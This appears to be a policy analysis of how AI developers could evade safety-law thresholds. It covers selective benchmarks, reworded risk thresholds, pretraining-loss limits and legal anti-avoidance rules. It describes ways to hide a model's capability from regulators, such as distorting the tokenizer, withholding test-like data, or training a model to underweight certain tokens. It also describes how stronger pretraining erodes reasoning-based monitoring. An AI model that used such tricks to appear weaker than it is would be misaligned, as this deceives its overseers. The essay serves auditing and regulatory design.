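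In the other test, the models ranked RNA sequences by how well they would work. The correlation between predicted and true results was 0.786 for Opus 4.8 and 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then added a measure of only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

Anthropic's reason for the new measure is sensible, because a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences. Anthropic also published both results. But a developer that chooses a measure after seeing the scores can often find one that supports the conclusion it wants. An auditor would want to know whether Anthropic would have added the new measure if Mythos Preview had won on the old one.

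Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. Anthropic dropped a hacking test called Cybench for this reason and added two harder ones. It also stopped reporting automated tests of AI research after its models had beaten the best human results on many of them. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish between models. But if a developer keeps replacing the tests its models pass, its latest results will always include many failures, which it can cite as evidence that its model is still below the threshold.

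When hard enough tests do not exist, a single task can decide the result. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task could change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If a law set its threshold at 10 hours, including or excluding that task could determine whether the law applied.

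### Combining many tests into one score

A regulator could make test selection less important by combining many results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests that many developers use. The method, by Ho and colleagues, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

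1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Ho and colleagues put models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, where a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They chose the capability and difficulty values that best fitted the published results of about 200 models. Their method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

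Lowering this index takes more effort than lowering a single score. Suppose the example company's model scores 50% on 40 equally informative benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 (an invented figure). Cutting one score to 30% would lower the index by only about 0.2 points. To lower it by 3 points, the company would have to cut 15 scores to 30%, or all 40 by about 7 percentage points.

The company could do more by influencing which benchmarks count. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index and calculated Opus 4.8's score from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used for earlier models. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3) on the same 11 tests. Each test has more than twice as much influence in a set of 11 as in a set of 25.

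An index is also too imprecise to settle close cases. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The best models have improved by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that interval covers about four months of progress. If there had been a threshold at 145, Google and a regulator could have honestly disagreed about whether the model had reached it.

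The more serious problem is that a general index does not measure any particular danger. A model with an average score might still be unusually good at virology. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, has the same problem. A general index would therefore be a poor trigger for safeguards against biological weapons. It suits rules about general capability, such as the EU's comparison with the most advanced models or the SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on how fast capability grows.

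### A threshold that Anthropic reworded

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two days later, it published the system card for Opus 4.8, which sets out both the old and new thresholds.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
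| What the model must do | Help significantly | Replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise need |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern", in which scarce expertise is the main barrier to making such weapons. It called the change a clarification and said its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would work under either wording.

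*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic raised the threshold, so a model below the new one might still have reached the old one. To reach the new threshold, a model must do the work of a rare expert, whereas significant help used to be enough. But the new wording also covers less destructive weapons, so Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* is not quite right to call the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass.

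The change probably made no difference for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below the old threshold and Opus 4.8 was weaker overall. It mattered more for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that this model had not crossed the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The old threshold described something similar, but also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The case shows that a company can change whether a model crosses a threshold by rewording the threshold, though it does not prove that Anthropic did this to keep Mythos 5 below it.

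No automated score can settle the new question either. MCNAIR's independent assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that Anthropic's conclusion about the next version rested mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model had shown either.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 the company specified that a model would not meet the second test if it greatly sped up research but something else kept overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway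 self-improvement, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it publishes with important information removed.

By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions in under three years. Some changes added thresholds, including one in 2025 for help to state weapons programs. Others weakened them. In 2024, for example, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own went from automatically triggering stronger safeguards to triggering only further testing. Companies need to revise their thresholds to correct early mistakes, so the number of revisions is weak evidence of manipulation. It is better evidence that a law should not let the company it regulates write the threshold alone.

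### Acting without proof

A developer can also apply the safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. A year later, it still found it hard to be confident about whether Opus 4.8 had reached this threshold, and it applied the safeguards again.

A company that accepts the safety duty has no reason to hold down the score, but it also has less reason to improve the test. Anthropic prioritized better tests for novel weapons over repairing its tests for known weapons, because its new public models get the safeguards for known weapons by default.

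Safeguards can also block legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, even for legitimate biologists, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. A developer with more biologists among its customers, or less concern about weapons, might prefer to argue that its model was below the threshold.

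### Why customers do not prevent low scores

Developers usually want high scores because customers use them to compare models. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, compares the model with rivals on coding, reasoning, office work and autonomous tasks. A developer that held these scores down to escape a safety duty would lose sales. An index built from popular benchmarks is partly protected from this manipulation for the same reason.

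Few customers choose a model because it can get past DNA screening. A developer can therefore test that skill badly without losing sales, and if the model scores high, the developer may have to block questions that customers would pay to ask. The results may appear in a system card of more than 200 pages, but buyers have little reason to look for them.

The two kinds of test sometimes overlap. A model needs programming skill to attack software, so a developer that advertised excellent programming would have trouble explaining a very poor hacking score. A similar check is possible in biology, because drug companies want models that are good at laboratory science. Anthropic used nine of its general life-science tests to support its conclusion about Opus 4.8. The model beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven.

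An auditor could also compare how the developer ran the tests it advertises with how it ran the weapons tests. If the developer gave the model its best tools and a full day for the advertised tests, but basic tools and an hour for the weapons tests, it should have to explain why.

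## Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A developer can calculate it right after pretraining, before the model has learned to refuse requests or use tools. It largely avoids two problems with hacking tests, which are that a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries and that the test stops being useful once every model passes it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

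In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as a safety trigger for a pause. A lower loss means a better model, so a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is.

### How to calculate loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token in a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then

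loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss.

Here are the results for two models on a text of two tokens:

| | Probabilities given to the correct tokens | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5 and 0.125 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Stronger model | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity, and limiting one also limits the other.

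### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. On this view, developers and regulators who want to follow AI progress should watch how well models predict text.

Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) gives a safety reason to care about pretraining in particular. OpenAI looks for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. As pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves OpenAI less to check. Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

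A developer that found a more efficient pretraining method would get a lower loss from the same number of operations. This would move its model closer to a perplexity limit but not to California's threshold, which is set in operations.

Under the proposal, developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a developer had complied. They list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged:

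- Developers' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure is detached from tests that people can act on. It does not tell anyone whether a model can attack a power grid, for example.
- The measure leaves out improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero, and it is hard to tell how much room for progress remains.

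### The loss data from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

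If developers had agreed to stop at a pretraining loss 0.1 below that of today's best model, they would reach the limit in about eight months at the new pace, rather than four and a half years at the old one.

METR estimates the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last.

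Anthropic published its curve on December 4, in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had been falling steadily before then. The two companies used different text, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

Epoch AI's and METR's indexes, which each combine many capability tests, show no matching acceleration. Three METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which can raise test scores while loss barely changes. They offered this only as a hypothesis, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that fit it well. The capability scores in these figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

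| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan attributes the difference mainly to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason at length.

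### How to raise a model's loss without weakening it

A developer could raise its model's loss per token by changing the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0. If the second model's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and needs only 200 tokens, its loss per token is 2.5. If a rule prohibited a loss per token below 2.2, only the first model would break it.

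This may already have affected OpenAI's data. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, which has about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's. Without that correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and the chart would hide some of the progress since GPT-4. A rule can avoid this problem by using the total loss divided by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives 0.5 for both models in the example.

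The choice of test text is harder to settle. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that models of equal capacity can have different losses depending on the test text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's curve had its shape partly because recent models train on more code, and OpenAI tested them on code. If the test text were code, a developer near a limit could instead leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program after the measurement.

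A shared test text would make this harder, especially if developers could not see it. Under a perplexity limit, a developer wants a worse score, so if it could see the text, it would search its training data for anything similar and remove it. Most benchmarks raise the opposite concern, that a developer will train its model on the questions to get a better score.

A developer could also affect the figure by changing the pretraining task, for example by training the model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words in the middle of a passage. The model might then have just as much knowledge but be worse at predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear whether such a change counts as manipulation, since a developer could have good technical reasons for it.

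Their most striking example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite if it gives zero probability to any token in the test text. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a subtler version would be enough for most purposes. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in a billion instead of one in two. The loss on each rises from 0.7 to 20.7, which raises the average by 0.1. That would cancel about eight months of OpenAI's recent progress, and users would hardly notice the change.

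An auditor could find this trick too, by checking which tokens contribute most to the loss. Larsen and colleagues also propose that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Kaplan notes that researchers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer that distorted its official figure would therefore still need an accurate one for its own engineers, and an auditor with access to internal records could look for it.

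### Moving effort to reinforcement learning

A developer can also obey the limit honestly and improve its models in other ways. Suppose the example company's next model reaches the limit halfway through pretraining. The company stops pretraining, as it promised, and spends the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning. Its reported loss is accurate, so an auditor would have nothing to correct, but the finished model may be more capable than the one it planned.

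Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would not affect. The study used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusted it for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date.

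At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the period. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which suggests that Ord's concern about code makes little difference, at least for open models.

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would slow progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure that it does. The leading models are closed, and no limit was in force during the period, so developers could work on pretraining and later training at the same time. Under a limit, they would move researchers and compute into later training, which could raise the 52%, though the figure could also fall if reinforcement learning ran out of easy gains. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained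 models may be good enough for a developer to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

Kaplan objects that this shift could make AI more dangerous as well as leave the limit incomplete. *An Alien Mind* provides some support for this. In it, Pachocki warns that a model trained hard enough to reach very difficult goals can learn to bend its apparently good principles to fit them. But the essay also describes better pretraining as a threat to monitoring, because the model needs to write down less of its reasoning. The evidence so far does not settle which kind of progress is riskier, and Kaplan calls Anthropic's own evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

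A limit would also leave developers free to keep discovering better pretraining methods. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could pretrain after a one-year pause as though it had six times as much compute. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal the methods in the meantime, or the developer could catch up very quickly once the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research into pretraining methods as well, although a regulator would find compliance with that restriction much harder to check than a loss figure.

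### The case for an imperfect limit

Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues favor a perplexity limit, though they rank it below other ways of slowing AI development. They expect that outsiders would notice gross manipulation and that developers could then amend the standard. They also think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared text set for testing every company's models. They consider the limit incomplete because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but not harmful unless it takes the place of a better rule. Developers could add limits on later training once they had a working agreement. Ivanov similarly notes that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

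This defense depends heavily on the auditors. Developers guard their pretraining code and data closely, and without access to both, an outsider could catch the missing letter but probably not a carefully chosen gap in the training data. Someone would also need the authority to amend the limit after a company finds a way around it, and the companies would have to agree to that in advance.

Kaplan would rather track several measures, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep working with outside evaluators who audit its practices. It has already published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to admit outside evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor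 such figures and report incidents.

Pachocki also wanted limits based on "other measurements", so the two proposals differ mainly in how much weight they give to loss. A developer would find it harder to hold down several measures at once than loss alone, and improvements from reinforcement learning would show up in at least one of them. But Kaplan's measures are harder to define and test than loss. Testers have to work hard to find out whether a model can evade monitoring, and Anthropic has already had trouble defining a threshold for automated AI research. Loss is most useful alongside these measures, because an evaluator can recalculate it from the pretrained model without relying on the developer's judgment.

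## Rules that make a threshold harder to escape

A law that uses more than one measure has to specify how they combine. Suppose the example company could spend $2 million to get its revenue below one threshold and $30 million to get its training compute below another, and complying with the duty would cost it $10 million a year.

| The duty applies if | The company escapes by getting below | Cost of escape | Result |
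|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue **and** compute are high | Either threshold | $2 million | Saves $8 million |
| Revenue **or** compute is high | Both thresholds | $32 million | Loses $22 million |

Under "and", the company can escape by getting below either threshold, so it pays only the smaller of the two sums. Under "or", it must get below both, which costs up to their total, or less if one step lowers both numbers. If the company could move its model and customers into a joint venture for $9 million, and neither threshold then applied, escaping would be profitable even under "or".

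### Why California used "and"

California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so the example company could escape them for $2 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the revenue test after Governor Newsom's expert group called compute an imperfect measure. The change removed small developers that compute alone would have covered. But because a developer must meet both tests, adding the second can't bring in dangerous models that the first missed. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he warned that smaller, specialized models might become just as dangerous as larger ones.

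The compute test exempts large companies that have only small models. If high revenue alone triggered the duty, thousands of US companies would have to publish safety frameworks for frontier models, even though almost none of them has trained one.

A legislature could avoid both problems by keeping compute as a requirement and using "or" only between financial measures. For example, the heavier duties could apply to any frontier developer with more than $500 million of revenue or more than $1 billion of yearly AI spending. Anthropic would have met this financial test in 2024 through its spending but not its revenue. The example company, with $1.05 billion of research spending, would have to lower both its revenue and its spending to escape. The July FRONTIER text joins revenue and spending with "and", so a developer can escape by lowering either one.

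Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger a developer's obligations. A developer can trade one for the other by choosing between text written by a model, which takes a lot of computation but little money, and text written by people, which is expensive but takes no computation. Each measure also covers gaps in the other. For example, a developer that buys data may not know how many operations the supplier used, but an auditor can read the price on the invoice.

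In their summary of workshops on how to define frontier AI, Toner and Fist describe two broader designs. The law can set a narrow threshold and use other criteria to bring in more models, or it can cover many companies and let them show that they deserve an exemption. The EU's 10^25 presumption follows the second design by placing the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model.

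### Averages, sliding scales and group totals

The US corporate alternative minimum tax applies to companies whose profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years, as CBPP's *Treasury Should Reject Lobbying Efforts to Further Weaken Corporate Minimum Tax* explains. Suppose California averaged revenue in the same way, and the example company had $520 million in each of the three years. To bring its average down to $500 million, it would have to postpone $60 million of sales instead of $20 million. At a 2% discount, escaping the duties for the first year would cost $1.2 million instead of $400,000, which is still far less than the cost of the duties.

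Averaging also helps companies that grow quickly. If the company had doubled its revenue each year to reach $520 million, its three-year average would be $303 million. A law could prevent this by covering any developer whose latest annual revenue or three-year average exceeds the threshold.

The global minimum tax covers a group if its revenue reached €750 million in at least two of the previous four years, so one artificially low year rarely lets a group escape. However, a fast-growing group gets an extra year before the tax applies. US securities rules make it harder to leave a category than to enter it. A company enters a category with heavier reporting duties when its public float reaches $75 million, and it generally stays there until its float falls below $60 million. If California had a similar gap, with an exit at $400 million, the example company would have to lose 23% of its revenue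 to get out. The gap would not stop a developer that is about to cross the threshold for the first time from staying below it, and such a developer has the strongest incentive to do so.

Sliding scales work well for payments. Pakistan's taxpayers stopped bunching when the notches became kinks, and the Windfall Clause uses brackets for the same reason. Safety duties are harder to divide, since a company can't usefully publish part of a safety framework. But a legislature could phase them in as a company's sales grow, for example by requiring incident reports first, then a framework, then an audit every three years and finally one every year. If it split the $10 million burden into four steps of $2.5 million, the example company would have reason to turn away at most about $8 million of sales to avoid each step, instead of $33 million to avoid the whole burden. The company would still gain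 by spending $400,000 to postpone $20 million of sales and avoid a single step, so phasing in the duties does more to discourage turning sales away than postponing them. It also creates four thresholds to argue about instead of one.

The minimum tax also shows how to add affiliates together. The IRS's *Alternative Minimum Tax—Corporations* (2023), a draft of the tax form, requires a company to list every member of its group with that member's profit or loss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, the tax applies to a US company with a foreign parent if the whole group earns more than $1 billion and the US part earns more than $100 million. A foreign group can't escape the tax by keeping its US company below $1 billion, but a group with only a small US business owes nothing. An AI law could require a similar list showing each affiliate's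 revenue and training compute. The list would show the regulator which companies the developer had counted as affiliates, but it would not settle which ones should count.

### Rules that look at purpose

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and many people and businesses responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect AI developers to be similarly creative in counting compute. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The rule was also enforced against people with no other crime to hide. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined 278 seizures under the rule and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them.

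The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a milder rule of the same kind. It forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get below the law's thresholds.

Many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule for taxes, which lets the authorities ignore a lawful arrangement that defeats the purpose of the tax law. Britain's 2013 rule applies only if the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must consult an independent panel before using the rule.

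Canada's Supreme Court applied such a rule in *Deans Knight* (2023). A company had about C$90 million of unused tax deductions, most of which it would lose if someone acquired control of it. An investor therefore took only a minority of the votes and secured its influence by contract. The court accepted that the investor had not acquired control in the strict legal sense, but denied the deductions because the contract gave it the equivalent of control. A similar rule could cover a developer that split itself into companies with no common owner but kept directing them by contract. However, the court did not rule until 15 years after the deal.

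SB 53 contains no anti-avoidance rule. AGORA's copy of the statute includes an instruction that it be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which could help the state argue over an undefined phrase such as "annual gross revenues". But that instruction is unlikely to let a court treat $495 million of correctly recorded revenue as $520 million. Under a general anti-avoidance rule, the state could count the software licenses that the example company delivered in January as December sales, if emails or unusual discounts showed that it had asked customers to wait so that it would stay under the threshold. The rule normally wouldn't apply to the sale of its consulting business, because that sale would really have made the company smaller.

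### A minimum tax on reported profit

The minimum tax is also the largest recent test of a rule that uses two measures of profit. Congress enacted it in 2022 because some companies reported large profits to shareholders and very little taxable income. A covered company pays the larger of its ordinary tax and 15% of the profit it reports to shareholders, after some adjustments. To owe less, it has to lower both figures, as it would to escape a threshold that joins two measures with "or".

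So far the tax appears to have raised very little. Congress's forecasters expected about $222 billion over ten years, including more than $34 billion in 2024. Ethington, Hoopes and Thornock (2025), in *The Corporate AMT Raises Little Revenue. Rescore And Repeal It*, searched public companies' annual reports and found only $572 million in disclosed payments. According to Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026), 15 companies reported paying the tax, and five of them accounted for the whole sum. The true total is probably higher, because private companies don't publish such reports and public ones can leave out small payments, but it would have to be about 60 times the disclosed amount to match the 2024 forecast.

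Brookings' *The limits of the new corporate AMT* attributes much of the problem to the tax's design. Congress kept several of the tax breaks that had made ordinary tax bills low, including fast depreciation and the research credit. A company can also subtract what it pays in minimum tax from later tax bills. An older version of the tax had the same features, and in the decade before its repeal in 2017, credits for past minimum tax payments gave back 40% of what it raised.

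The tax doesn't seem to have discouraged tax planning either. Bloomberg Government reports a survey of 64 tax executives in which 13.4% said their companies did less planning because of the tax and 23.3% said they did more. The survey went to people with an interest in the tax, many of whom had reason to dislike it, so these figures are weak evidence about companies in general. One executive wrote that many companies were planning their affairs to avoid falling under the tax.

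Meta's experience suggests that a second measure of income can catch what the first one misses. In 2025 Congress let companies deduct research costs from earlier years all at once, which lowered their taxable income but not the profit they reported to shareholders. According to the tax policy institute ITEP, Meta announced that the minimum tax would reduce its new tax breaks by $16 billion. The Treasury later issued guidance that let companies shrink the profit figure used for the minimum tax, and Meta booked a benefit of more than $8 billion (Pinner 2026, *Meta Made $8B From Treasury Guidance On Minimum Tax*).

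The effect on the total was small in any case. ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* reports that 706 large corporations paid an average federal rate of 10.4% on their US profits in 2025, the lowest rate ITEP has found in more than 40 years.

A benefit-sharing pledge based on reported profit should therefore allow no deductions. The Windfall Clause follows this rule by using profit before tax. Such a pledge could still make companies' accounts less informative to investors. Brookings cites research showing that this happens when taxes depend on published accounts.

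### Designating a model below the threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. It can act on its own or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the estimated cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. The example company's distilled student took only 4.5×10^24 operations to train, but the Commission could give it the same duties as a larger model if it performed nearly as well as its teacher and thousands of businesses used it.

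The Commission has already used a power like this under the Digital Markets Act. That law presumes a platform is important enough to regulate if, among other tests, it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In 2023 Apple argued that its Safari browser was three browsers, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one browser. The iPad's operating system had too few monthly users to meet the test, but the Commission investigated it and designated it for regulation in April 2024. It found that the system had 11 times the required number of business users, and that its monthly user count was close to the threshold and likely to rise.

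The Commission can also exempt a service that meets the numerical thresholds. In February 2024 it decided not to regulate Apple's iMessage or three Microsoft services, including the search engine Bing.

The investigation into iPadOS took almost eight months, and Apple then had six more to comply. Such a delay matters more for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months, than for an operating system that people use for years. A regulator could designate the developer or a whole family of models, so that a new release would not restart the process.

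California considered giving its attorney general part of this power. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation and use measures other than compute. But the attorney general could not have added developers with few resources or those well behind the frontier, even if their models seemed dangerous. The final law includes no equivalent power.

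### Auditors, whistleblowers and penalties

A regulator needs reliable information to use any of these rules well. Itemized accounts of cost and compute would help, but someone independent has to check them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. Illinois kept an audit requirement, but the developer hires its own auditor.

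An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why that matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a two-year trial with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

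AI regulators could assign and pay auditors in the same way. Repeat checks would work well for revenue or chip-hours, where a second auditor should get the same number from the same records. They would work less well when auditors have to make a judgment, for example about whether a round of training made a model safer or more capable.

Employees can reveal what a company's records leave out. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of the cases, while auditors had exposed 10%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%.

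SB 53 offers no such reward. According to AGORA's copy, the bill protects employees who report a violation or a serious danger, and a developer that punishes one of them must prove it had independent reasons. But these protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents, whereas the July version covered every employee. Accountants and sales managers, who are the most likely to know about delayed invoices or relabeled research, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report a violation of law, and asking customers to wait until January may not be one.

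The penalties are also small compared with the possible savings. Suppose the example company hid $25 million of revenue and skipped its safety framework, four quarterly reports to the state and the risk summaries for three models. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the fine for those eight omissions would be $8 million. If the company had a one in four chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be $2 million, compared with $10 million saved. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to remove the incentive.

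Earlier proposals came closer. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first offense and 30% for later ones, but only when a model caused harm or an imminent threat. For a $250 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $25 million and $75 million.

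Fines deter evasion, but a company that avoids a threshold lawfully owes no fine. Even under an anti-avoidance rule, it risks little if the worst outcome is having to perform the duties it tried to escape. US tax law therefore adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax when a transaction has no real purpose except to save tax, and 40% if the company did not disclose the transaction. An AI law could also penalize undisclosed arrangements more heavily, which would give developers a reason to report doubtful ones.

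### Certainty, small developers and lobbying

One of the main advantages of a numerical threshold is that a company can know its duties in advance. Designation powers and anti-avoidance rules make that harder. Courts can also limit a regulator's discretion. US regulators designated the insurer MetLife as a threat to financial stability in 2014, and a federal judge overturned the designation in 2016, partly because the regulators had not considered what it would cost the company.

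The objection is weaker for designation, because the duties start only after the company has been given notice and reasons and has had time to comply. An anti-avoidance rule, by contrast, applies to what a company has already done. Britain's demanding test protects ordinary business decisions, and a regulator could also let developers ask for a ruling before they reorganize. A developer planning an unusual deal for honest reasons would still face some uncertainty.

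Wide triggers can burden small developers. The Center for Data Innovation describes excessive coverage as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. The best answer is to attach only light duties to a wide trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter to pick models for closer examination, and Toner and Fist suggest starting with a register of large models. Even filing a form can be a burden, and one executive in the minimum tax survey complained that thousands of companies had to file although few would owe anything. A form asking only for revenue, compute and affiliates would take much less work, since a frontier developer should already have this information.

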